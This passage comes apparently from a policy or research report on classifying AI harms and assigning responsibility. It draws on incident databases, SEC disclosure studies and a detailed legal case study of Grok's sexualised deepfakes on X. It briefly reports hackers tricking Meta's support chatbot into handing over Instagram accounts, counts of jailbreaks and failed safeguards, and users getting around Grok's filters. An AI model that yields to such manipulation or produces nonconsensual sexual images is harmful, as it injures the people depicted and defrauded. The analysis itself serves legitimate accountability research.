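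The definitions also affect how often each of the four kinds of harm appears in the databases. An enabling capability that nobody has yet misused counts as an issue or a hazard, so incident counts exclude it. An illegal image that stays on its maker's laptop will also rarely appear unless the police make an arrest.

### Attackers and private users as deployers

AIID has separate fields for the developer and the deployer. Its definition of a deployer covers anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, including scammers and private users. The man who ordered the nude picture in the Ghent case would be a deployer in AIID, though probably not under EU law. AIAAIC records an "operator" instead, according to Violet Turri and Rachel Dzombak's comparison in *Why We Need to Know More*. The fields that the OECD describes cover the harm and its victims, but not the developer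 or deployer.

AI Incident Database editors do not always apply their own definitions strictly. An entry about alleged Russian disinformation in the 2024 US election lists the political philosopher Aleksandr Dugin as both developer and deployer, although he is unlikely to have trained a model.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* adds its own categories and attributes 69 of its 202 incidents to human causes, such as abuse of AI tools, and only 10 to developers. But its developer category covers functions that are objectionable in themselves, such as nudification. A deepfake made with a general image editor that has weak filters would presumably be counted as human abuse, not as the developer's fault. The figures therefore don't show that developers are to blame for only 5 per cent of incidents.

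*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studies 962 incidents using AIID's own labels. The developer and deployer were the same in almost 45 per cent of them. Neither was known in 9.4 per cent, and 80 per cent of those incidents involved deepfakes.

Of the 48 incidents for which editors had recorded a response, 33 per cent involved one known party that was both developer and deployer, and almost as many, 29 per cent, had no known developer or deployer. Most of these responses came from someone other than the companies. After fake nudes of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023, parents organised meetings, the school promised lessons on AI misuse, and the police investigated without recovering any images. Forty-eight incidents are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that identifying the responsible company does little unless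 somebody has the power to demand an answer from it. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get more substantial responses than individuals do. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month when its AI harmed an organisation, but responded with a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public.

### Other ways of classifying harm

The MIT AI Risk Repository merges 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains, such as misinformation and discrimination, and 24 narrower risk types. Simon Mylius used software to apply the seven domains to the AI Incident Database. The database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, 261 under failures and limitations of AI systems, and 219 under discrimination and toxicity.

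The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, designed a different framework in *Adding structure to AI Harm*. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of civil liberties. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the framework requires an entity that experiences the harm and a direct link to an AI system.

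*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types of harm. Representational harm demeans or stereotypes a social group. Allocative harm deprives people of money or opportunities, and quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harm damages relations between people, for example through harassment or loss of privacy, and social system harm damages institutions or public information.

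| Kind of harm | MIT repository | CSET | Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to persons | Split among privacy, fraud, unsafe use and other types | Most tangible harm and some intangible harm | Mostly interpersonal harm, with some allocative harm |
| Illegal artifact | No category of its own | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| Enabling capability | Dangerous capabilities; cyberattacks and weapons | Partly covered by harm that may occur | No category of its own |
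| Reputational or market harm | Split between false information and economic devaluation of human work | Financial loss and some intangible harm | Mostly allocative or interpersonal harm |
| Examples outside the four kinds | Concentration of power; environmental damage | Damage to democratic norms | Representational and social system harm |

None of these schemes has a category for material that is illegal in itself, so a prosecutor could not use them to separate a lawful fake from a criminal one. Researchers may have omitted such a category because they want labels that mean the same thing in countries with different laws.

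The MIT scheme also builds the actor's intent into some of its categories. Suppose a chatbot invents a story that a builder is a thief, and a rival of a different builder uses the same chatbot to write the same story about him. The first case belongs under false information and the second probably under malicious use, although both builders lose the same amount of business. Under harm-first allocation, an analyst would classify both cases as reputational harm before asking who caused it.

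### Who gets hurt by generative AI

Li and colleagues presented their study in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They combined the AIID and AIAAIC databases and kept the 499 incidents that involved generative AI. They left out the OECD's monitor because its selection is automated and its definition is broader. Two of the researchers coded every incident, allowing up to two groups of victims and two harms for each, and settled all disagreements by discussion.

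Impersonation or identity theft was the most common harm, with 108 incidents. Political manipulation came next with 95, followed by 69 cases in which people lost control of copyrighted work or their own likeness. Sexualisation accounted for 46 and loss of life for five, though the study came out before most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. Of the 80 incidents of reputational harm, 58 were a loss of confidence or trust, which mostly affected people who had used or built the AI. The other 22 involved defamation, which is much closer to reputational harm in the sense used in harm-first allocation.

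Most incidents hurt people who had not used the AI, such as the subject of a deepfake. An earlier study of 639 incidents had instead found that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier study covered AI of all kinds. That is plausible, but the earlier study used language models to classify incidents, which may explain some of the difference.

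Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, more than any other cause. Invented facts contributed to 56, successful attempts to trick a model to 19 and failed safeguards to 13. The coders were looking for whatever contributed most directly to the harm, so these counts don't show that users deserve most of the blame. If a nudification app had no safeguards, for example, the coders would record the customer's malice but might record nothing about the app. One clue about the rest of the value chain is that, in the incidents where the researchers could identify the nudification tool, its makers had built it on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion.

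When a report did not establish whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, one woman had her dog put down after a chatbot persuaded her to, and they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. The counts therefore include some harms that may never have happened.

These results strengthen one argument for identifying the kind of harm before assigning responsibility. Someone who appears in a deepfake has not accepted the terms of service, seen a warning or benefited from the product, so rules based on the contract between a company and its customer will not protect them. The results do not show which company should protect them.

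### What companies tell investors about AI risks

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings in *Whose Risks Count?* to identify which AI harms companies treat as a danger to themselves.

Pooling the three databases and removing duplicates left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, with 6,129 from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, processed each record and the articles it cited. It labeled the incident's risk type (one of MIT's 24), who suffered the harm, the level at which the harm arose, and the provider and deployer, quoting a passage to support each label. It identified providers and deployers using the AI Act's definitions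 instead of the databases' labels.

The researchers checked the coding with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The model and a human coder scored 0.92 on 100 incidents. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, recoded a tenth of all incidents, and the two models scored 0.88 to 0.90 on the risk type and 0.86 to 0.92 on the provider. The deployer, the role that databases define least consistently, was also among the hardest to code, with a lower score of 0.66 to 0.84.

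Only 2,230 of the incidents involved an SEC-registered company, and 1,901 of those had filings from both before and after the incident. For each one, the researchers checked whether the company's filings mentioned that type of risk. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful content, so this risk counts as disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and no filing mentioned that type of risk before or after the incident.

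Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for half of the 1,901 incidents. They disclosed it at some point for 67 per cent of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on the AI itself), but for only 2 per cent of social system harms (damage to public information, disinformation and surveillance, and concentration of power). Companies that disclose many risks will match some incidents by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. By chance, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social system harms, but they actually did so for 62 and 1 per cent.

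Disclosure also varied with the company's role.

| Company's role in the incident | Share of incidents whose risk type it had disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Only provided the AI system | 58% |
| Provided and deployed it | 38% |
| Only deployed it | 24% |

This gap does not show that providers are more responsible than deployers, or even more honest. Some of it probably comes from Tesla, which had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 per cent of its incidents. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes private drivers, so when a customer's Tesla crashes, the company would usually count only as the provider. A retailer that rents a chatbot may also rely on a general warning about defective products, which the researchers would not have counted.

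Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference between types of harm arises because companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A driver can sue over a crash, but an individual reader usually can't sue over a decline in public debate. Fraud fits this explanation too. In 42 per cent of fraud incidents, companies never disclosed the relevant risk, and the researchers attribute this partly to platforms' legal protection from liability for other people's posts. If they are right, the filings largely reflect how the law already allocates liability, so they can't be used to judge whether that allocation is fair.

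Even existing disclosures are weak evidence that a company accepts responsibility. Almost half of the valid matches in a sample relied on a general statement, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Most companies began to mention AI risks after the release of ChatGPT, whether or not they had had an incident.

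The study has a large gap in its coverage of AI misuse. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43 per cent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of the 1,901 that the researchers could match to filings. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records listed no provider or deployer. Others involved companies not registered with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

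The 1,706 incidents are a problem for any scheme whose first step is to identify which company had control. One can at least classify the harm without knowing whose software was involved. But classifying an incident as a harm to persons does not identify anyone the victim can sue.

### Eight incidents sorted into the four kinds

The eight incidents below illustrate how the four kinds of harm apply to real events. The selection deliberately includes awkward cases, so it is not representative. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions bombings planned with the help of AI. In one of them, on New Year's Day 2025, an American soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel.

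| Incident | Kind of harm | Actors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller clones a son's voice and cheats two Canadians out of money for invented legal fees | Harm to persons | The caller; the maker of the voice tool; whoever handled the payment | Richards and colleagues |
| Fake nudes of girls, made with an AI app, circulate in Almendralejo, Spain | Harm to persons; illegal artifact | Those who made and shared the pictures; the app's provider; the developer of its model; platforms | Richards and colleagues |
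| A soldier consults ChatGPT before the Las Vegas explosion | Harm to persons; perhaps enabling capability | The soldier; OpenAI; sellers of the materials | *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* |
| Hackers persuade Meta's support chatbot to give them other people's Instagram accounts | Harm to persons; enabling capability | The hackers; Meta as developer, deployer and platform | Allmendinger and colleagues |
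| A chatbot accuses a journalist of crimes like those in the court cases the journalist had covered | Reputational harm | The chatbot's provider; the model's developer, if different | *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* |
| Turkish news sites lose most of their traffic from Google | Market harm; the damage to press freedom fits none | Google | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell files a bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors | None, unless somebody paid for the wasted work | The firm and its lawyers; the maker of the AI tool | Atherton and McGregor |
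| AI-written stories flood magazines, and editors stop taking submissions | None | The people who sent the stories; chatbot providers | Li and colleagues |

The Almendralejo case shows why one label per incident can mislead. In 2024 a Spanish youth court convicted 15 minors of creating child abuse images and of offences against their victims' moral integrity. It therefore treated the images as both illegal artifacts and harm to persons. Allmendinger and colleagues allow each incident only one risk type, so a coder would have to leave out one of these harms. The case also shows a weakness in AIID's labels, because Richards and colleagues place it among the incidents with no known developer or deployer, although the court later identified the people who had used the app.

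Sorting harms by kind helps least when one company fills every role. The hackers' victims lost control of their accounts, which is harm to persons, and the chatbot's capability to reassign accounts made the theft possible. Both the harm and the capability trace back to Meta. However, AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, so anyone using its labels to divide responsibility between companies and their attackers would first have to separate the two.

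The classification of the Las Vegas case depends on how much ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the soldier information already available on the internet, along with warnings. If so, it may have saved him an hour of searching, and the sellers of the fuel and fireworks did more to make the explosion possible.

The harm from the bankruptcy motion is hard to classify, but the firm is clearly responsible because it signed the document and lawyers have a duty to check what they file. A court can punish a lawyer for false citations without finding that anybody lost money. Harm-first allocation is meant for the opposite problem, and using it here would only delay the answer, since the responsibility comes from the lawyer's role.

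Identifying the harm and the actor does little to help assign responsibility in the magazine cases. Submitting a story is lawful, even if it is bad and a chatbot wrote it, and the chatbot did what its user asked. The damage came from the number of submissions, so a magazine that sued any one sender would have almost nothing to claim. The editors protected themselves by closing their submission pages, which also shut out the human writers they wanted to publish.

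## One episode under all four headings: Grok's sexualised images

The sexualised images that spread on X around New Year 2026 were known to come from the chatbot Grok, because it posted them from its own account. For many of the deepfakes in the incident databases, nobody knows which software made the picture. xAI had trained Grok, X had built it into the social network, and Elon Musk owned both companies. Victims, regulators and prosecutors have since pursued the two companies under very different laws, often over the same pictures.

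### From a public request to a paywall

X added Grok in December 2024 as a feature for paying users. They could tag @grok under a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would post the result as a public reply. A year later X opened image generation to everyone, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. Anyone could reply to a stranger's holiday photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered version under the original, where her friends could see it.

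Such requests multiplied during December. Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged roughly 12 to 16, which AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) dates to 28 December. A chatbot will write an apology if someone asks for one, so the text is poor evidence of what xAI knew. But French authorities were investigating by 2 January, and by then the company almost certainly knew about the problem.

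On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety team used almost the same words. In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, Salvaggio (2026) takes the statement to imply that Grok is a neutral tool and that its users bear all the responsibility. The comparison with uploading is doubtful, because someone who uploads a picture already has it, while a user who tagged Grok had only a photograph of a clothed person and a one-sentence request to alter it.

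X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 12 January. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), xAI said in mid-January that it had restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". In early February Reuters reporters could still get sexualised pictures from Grok, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

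### How many images Grok made

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. In 53 per cent of them, people wore very little, and 81 per cent of those people were women. About 2 per cent of the images showed someone who looked under 18, in some cases under five, though not all of these children were scantily dressed. Six per cent showed public figures, a third of them politicians. The group also collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images, and found that 95 per cent of mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts.

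These are shares of a sample, and estimates of the total vary. Salvaggio cites an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh that put the rate at about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or 160,000 a day. Oh's count covered 24 hours in early January, when the craze may have been at its peak.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. It corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have moved the estimate by several thousand in either direction. The group also counted swimwear as sexualised, and a picture of a child in a bikini is not always illegal. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how common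 sexualised images of children were than of how many crimes people committed.

### Harm to persons: St. Clair, Doe and Asato

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She alleges that users had Grok turn photographs of her into sexual images, and that Grok altered one of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini, according to Newsday. She also says xAI failed to act on her requests to remove the pictures (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). Her lawyers call Grok a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed", The Verge reported. Others have used the same legal theories against opioid makers and chatbot companies.

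So far the parties have mostly fought over where the case should be heard. In January a federal judge refused St. Clair emergency relief and asked why the suit should not move to Texas (Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026)). In July a judge refused to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked an appeal court to prevent it (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026)). xAI has also sued her in Texas, arguing that she broke the terms of service by suing in New York, and has asked the court there to let its suit proceed (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

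A proposed class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), has made more progress. The original complaint, filed in California on 23 January, alleged that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it. The case now has four pseudonymous plaintiffs. One, a woman in South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it and posted the result. A man from New Jersey found two altered versions of a shirtless photograph. Both reported the images to X, but the federal law requiring platforms to take down such images did not yet apply.

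In February the fourth plaintiff learned that police had arrested her father over CSAM. She alleges that he had used Grok to generate images that made it look as if the two of them had had sex when she was a minor. Nobody shared these images on X, so her complaint against Musk's companies can only concern what Grok generated, not how a social network spread it.

She also appears to have no contract with them, since nobody alleges that she used X. The other three did use it, and xAI argued that by clicking "Got it" on an update notice, they had accepted a clause requiring them to sue in northern Texas. Most deepfake victims have no such contract, but on X the victim and the person who digitally undressed her may both be customers of the same corporate group, which can then use the platform's terms to defend its image generator. The judge, P. Casey Pitts, has since declined to pause the case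 or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He has not yet had to decide whether xAI is liable.

Five children have brought another class action against xAI. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office mentions the suit in *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), which defends the state's law.

The British MP Jess Asato is suing the company behind Grok, now called SpaceXSI, in the High Court for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Users had Grok make sexualised images of her, including a video in which somebody chloroforms her before a sexual assault. The company filed its defence on 29 October. It says it removed the images that broke its terms, including that video. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining images as AI-generated and implausible,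 so Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

The argument has some force, because a picture that nobody believes reveals nothing about her body. But English judges have accepted since *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private whether it is true or false. Asato's complaint is also partly about humiliation, which does not require anyone to be fooled. She wants an order requiring permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her, and the company denies she is entitled to one.

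### Illegal artifacts: the inquiries in Paris and London

A prosecutor can act without St. Clair or Asato if the picture itself is illegal, but many of Grok's pictures were not clearly illegal. A realistic image of child abuse is illegal in most of the countries involved, while a fake picture of an adult in a bikini is lawful in many places. xAI blocked revealing images only where they are illegal. This dealt with the harm that depends on a picture being illegal but left much of the harm to persons unaddressed, because a woman in a country with weak laws is no less humiliated than one in London.

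French prosecutors have gone furthest against the companies and the people who run them. They investigated the deepfakes as part of a wider inquiry into X, which also covers Holocaust denial by Grok and the alleged promotion of extremist content. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February (Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026)). Musk did not attend an interview on 20 April, and in May the case passed to investigating judges. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor wants the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X Corp and two xAI companies under formal investigation. In French law this step comes before any trial and is not a finding of guilt. In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling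 for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*).

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, but only into the company that provides X. It is examining whether the company properly assessed the risk of illegal content and took proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October the regulator narrowed the case to duties about illegal content and set aside the child-safety duties without making findings. Its child-safety concerns were about age checks for pornography and not directly about Grok, so the main part of the Grok case continues.

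A user who asks for an illegal image also commits a wrong. Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had allegedly used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) mocked the company for suing over a problem that it was itself being sued for, but both can be responsible. If the allegations are true, the man broke the law by requesting the images, and xAI may still have been careless in supplying them.

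### Enabling capability: the editor itself

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 over how Musk's companies offered the editor. The defendants are SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that used to have xAI in their names. Both states rely on consumer protection law and accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that supplying the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

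Oregon's extra claim fits the idea of an enabling capability better than the deception claims do. If X had said openly that Grok would undress anyone, it would have misled nobody, but the editor would have been just as dangerous. The deception claims are easier to prove, because the states can compare what the companies promised with what Grok did.

The possible penalties are modest for a group of this size. Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, and it wants the court to count every misleading statement, omission and unfair tactic separately. A hundred violations would cost at most $2.5 million. Virginia's maximum is $2,500 per violation. A court order to change the editor could matter far more, particularly if a judge specifies what Grok must refuse.

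In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making and spreading sexualised images of people in the Netherlands without their consent. Offlimits, an organisation that combats online abuse, had brought urgent proceedings. The company faces a penalty for each day it fails to comply. Unlike a takedown request, the order also protects victims who have not found their pictures. However, the ruling was provisional and covers only people in the Netherlands.

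The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle examined three annual risk reports from X and found that none assessed Grok, even though Grok was part of the site or at least closely connected to it. One report classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X had acknowledged generative AI as a source of risk without naming its own chatbot. This omission is good evidence against X, because a company can't easily claim to have managed a risk that it left out of its assessment. As of 3 December, the Commission had not reached a decision.

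The new bans on nudification tools would not settle these cases even if they applied retroactively. The EU's ban would not cover many of the bikini images that made Grok notorious. AI Forensics warned in January that laws limited to explicit material do not cover other humiliating edits, such as removing a Muslim woman's hijab.

### Reputation and markets: a weaker fit

A defamation claim over the Grok images is weak if viewers know that the pictures are fake. On X, they could usually see the original photograph, the request and Grok's reply in the same thread, and few people who read "put her in a bikini" above a picture would conclude that the woman had posed for it. The images can look like an attack on reputation at first, though, and Law360 included the *Doe* case in a roundup of defamation suits (Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*).

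The outcome could differ if somebody copied the picture to another site without the request that produced it. Viewers might believe the picture, and an employer or advertiser might react. Whoever removed the request would be the obvious defendant, and xAI would argue that its own post had deceived nobody. None of the main lawsuits seems to depend on lost customers or income, and this heading has so far mattered little in the dispute.

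Musk's companies did not obviously suffer in the market either. Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* reported in early January that X's head of product had boasted of record engagement and that xAI had just raised $20 billion, more than expected. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to increase X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. If so, bad publicity was an incentive rather than a deterrent.

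### The case for blaming the users

xAI's defence begins with the fact that Grok did not choose its victims. Each image started with a person who picked a photograph and typed a request, usually under somebody else's post. Criminal law generally puts most of the blame on whoever decides to harm a particular person, and the company had forbidden explicit images of real people without their consent. After Virginia and Oregon sued, X's safety team said that users had deliberately got around the safeguards, and that the company had since tightened them and worked with the police. In the *Asato* case, SpaceXSI similarly argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

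No company can build a perfect filter either. On a service as large as X, even a very low failure rate would leave many victims, so the number of victims does not prove carelessness. Even AI Forensics, a sharp critic of the company, accepts that nobody can eliminate every harmful output.

A filter also has to distinguish between requests that look alike. A woman may want to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it, and a cartoonist may want to satirise a politician by showing him in one. Grok often cannot verify that the person in a photograph is the one asking. Refusing every such edit would frustrate many harmless users, and malicious users could move to another tool. The first man convicted under the Take It Down Act, for example, had used many different tools.

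The defence would be persuasive for a company whose careful safeguards had occasionally failed. It would also be largely right about the users, who remain responsible for what they asked for, but their responsibility does not rule out the company's.

### Design and automatic publication

Grok's failures in late December do not look occasional. About half of the images in the sample AI Forensics collected showed people wearing very little, and users had obtained them with simple requests. X's claim about deliberate circumvention does not explain why Grok complied when strangers openly asked it to put women in bikinis, though it may be true of some of the most extreme material, or of what users did after the January restrictions.

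By 13 and 14 January, scantily dressed people appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of Grok's images on X. The paywall may explain some of the fall, since verified users had made only 22 per cent of the images before it, and the people who remained may have asked for different things. Still, a fall within days of a public outcry suggests that the company could have reduced the problem earlier, and the company will struggle to argue that this was technically impossible in December.

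Salvaggio lists the points at which xAI could influence a picture. The company chose the training data and wrote the standing instructions that Grok receives with every request. One of these instructions was that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that somebody is underage. A company can also have software rewrite a user's request before it reaches the image model, or check the finished picture. Grok identified some pictures as unsuitable for work but posted them behind a warning that anyone could click through, although the same check could have blocked them.

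Rewriting users' requests especially undermines the claim that users determined the content. Asato says xAI has admitted that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". If the court agrees that this happened with the images of her, part of what humiliated her came from xAI's software, not the user.

How Grok published its images is even harder to defend, because it has nothing to do with the limits of filters. In the Ghent case, the former partner received a picture privately and then had to decide to post it. If he had instead tagged Grok under the swimming school's latest post on X, parents could have seen the fake before he did. xAI and X could have sent edited photographs only to the user who asked, or held them back until the person shown agreed. Either measure would have worked on pictures that every filter had missed. A determined harasser could still have posted a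 private result, but would have had to use his own name or account.

The law professor Ari Waldman told Axios that Section 230 may not protect X either, since X's own AI tools created the images. X might reply that the user supplied the photograph and the idea. No appeal court has settled the matter.

This reply is less complete for the images in the *Doe* case that never reached X. The company did not publish those images, and the father's guilt, if the allegations are true, far exceeds anyone else's. The plaintiff needs to show that Grok should have refused to make a sexual image from a photograph of a child, a request that is much easier to recognise than one for a borderline swimsuit picture.

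### One corporate group with several roles

Which company a claimant pursues has determined which laws apply, even though the companies share an owner. Name changes make this harder to follow. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, and is now SpaceXSI.

| Proceeding | Who is pursued | Acts at issue | Main kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *St. Clair v. xAI* | xAI | Making and posting the images; unsafe design | Harm to persons; enabling capability |
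| *Doe v. xAI* | xAI | Making the images, posting most of them, lack of safeguards | Harm to persons; illegal artifact in one plaintiff's case |
| Asato's claim | SpaceXSI | Design and training; use of her personal data | Harm to persons |
| Virginia and Oregon | SpaceX, X Corp. and two former xAI companies | Misleading safety claims; in Oregon, also unsafe supply | Enabling capability |
| Ofcom | X's provider | Assessing and limiting illegal content | Illegal artifact |
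| European Commission | X | Assessing and reducing the risks of adding Grok | Enabling capability; illegal artifact |
| Paris prosecutors | X Corp, two xAI companies, Musk and Yaccarino | Spread of sexual deepfakes, among other alleged offences | Illegal artifact |

Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction because the Online Safety Act does not cover every AI service, according to Digital Policy Alert. But Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation that month into both X and xAI, since both may have processed the victims' personal data. The Digital Services Act has a similar gap. AI Forensics points out that it covers Grok on X but did not cover Grok's own website and app, where users could make far more explicit pictures. A corporate group under pressure over one service can tighten the rules there and leave the other unchanged.

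Starting from the harm exposes this gap. If a man makes a fake nude of his colleague on Grok's website and posts it on X, she suffers the same injury as if he had made it on X. A regulator that looks only at the platform can ask why X spread the picture, but not why Grok made it. AI Forensics wants the Commission to make model providers jointly responsible with the platforms that embed their models. That would be sensible where the two share an owner, because neither can plausibly claim to have had no influence over the other.

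Separating the harms also helps to test arguments. The claim that everyone could see the images were fake is a good answer to a defamation suit, a doubtful answer to a claim about dignity, and mostly irrelevant to whether Grok should have had better safeguards. Removing a picture promptly may limit the harm to the woman it shows, but it doesn't prevent Grok from generating another one.

The sorting was much less useful for deciding who within the group should be held responsible. The harms under all four headings trace back to Musk's companies, and plaintiffs have advanced their lawsuits by identifying particular acts, such as training the model, posting its replies or promising that it was safe. If a London court awarded Asato £40,000, she would have little reason to care how SpaceXSI and X divided the bill, as long as one of them paid. But if somebody else had built an independent developer's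 model into a social network, the same division could determine whether the developer owed anything.

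## The argument for separating harms first, premise by premise

Sorting the harms in the Grok episode exposed some weak defences but did little to divide responsibility among Musk's companies. The general case for sorting harms first has four premises:

1. We can tell the four kinds of harm apart.
2. Different actors control the points at which the four kinds arise.
3. Responsibility should follow control, knowledge and gain.
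4. If we assign each kind separately, every victim has somebody to hold responsible.

Together, the premises support identifying the kind of harm first, then finding out who controlled the point where it arose, and then asking whether that actor knew of the danger or profited from it. Most of the argument is factual, so evidence from laws, incidents and lawsuits can count against it. But the claim that responsibility should depend on control, knowledge and profit is moral, and someone could reject it without disputing any fact.

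### Telling the four kinds apart

A single picture can fall under all four headings, as the one in Ghent does, but the headings are still distinct because one complaint can fail while another succeeds. A viewer who knows a nude is fake, for example, may think no less of the woman, although the picture still humiliates her. Theft and criminal damage are distinct in the same way, even though a burglar who breaks a window commits both.

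A more worrying problem is that the four headings are based on different criteria. Harm to persons and reputational harm describe what a victim loses, "illegal artifact" describes the legal status of a file, and "enabling capability" describes a cause. A library with separate shelves for novels, French books, large print and new arrivals would have the same problem, because a new French novel in large print belongs on all four. One incident can likewise fit several headings, so harm-first allocation works only if an analyst may give it several labels.

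Larger schemes have the same problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The paper concedes that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under two of them, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". It separates the two by whether the harm requires a person to use the AI as a weapon or could also result from an accident or an AI acting against human goals. That distinction supports widening the definition of an enabling capability to cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

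The four kinds also omit harms to society. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They put five risks above 10 per cent even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Two of these, dangerous capabilities and weapons (both 12 per cent), fit under enabling capability. The other three, environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) and the concentration of power (11 per cent), fit none of the four kinds.

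These percentages are averages of experts' beliefs. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, and people who worry about a risk may be more likely to study it. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm. The threshold is also odd for economic risks. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. But even if the estimates are inaccurate, they show that people who study AI risk worry about harms that don't fit any category in harm-first allocation.

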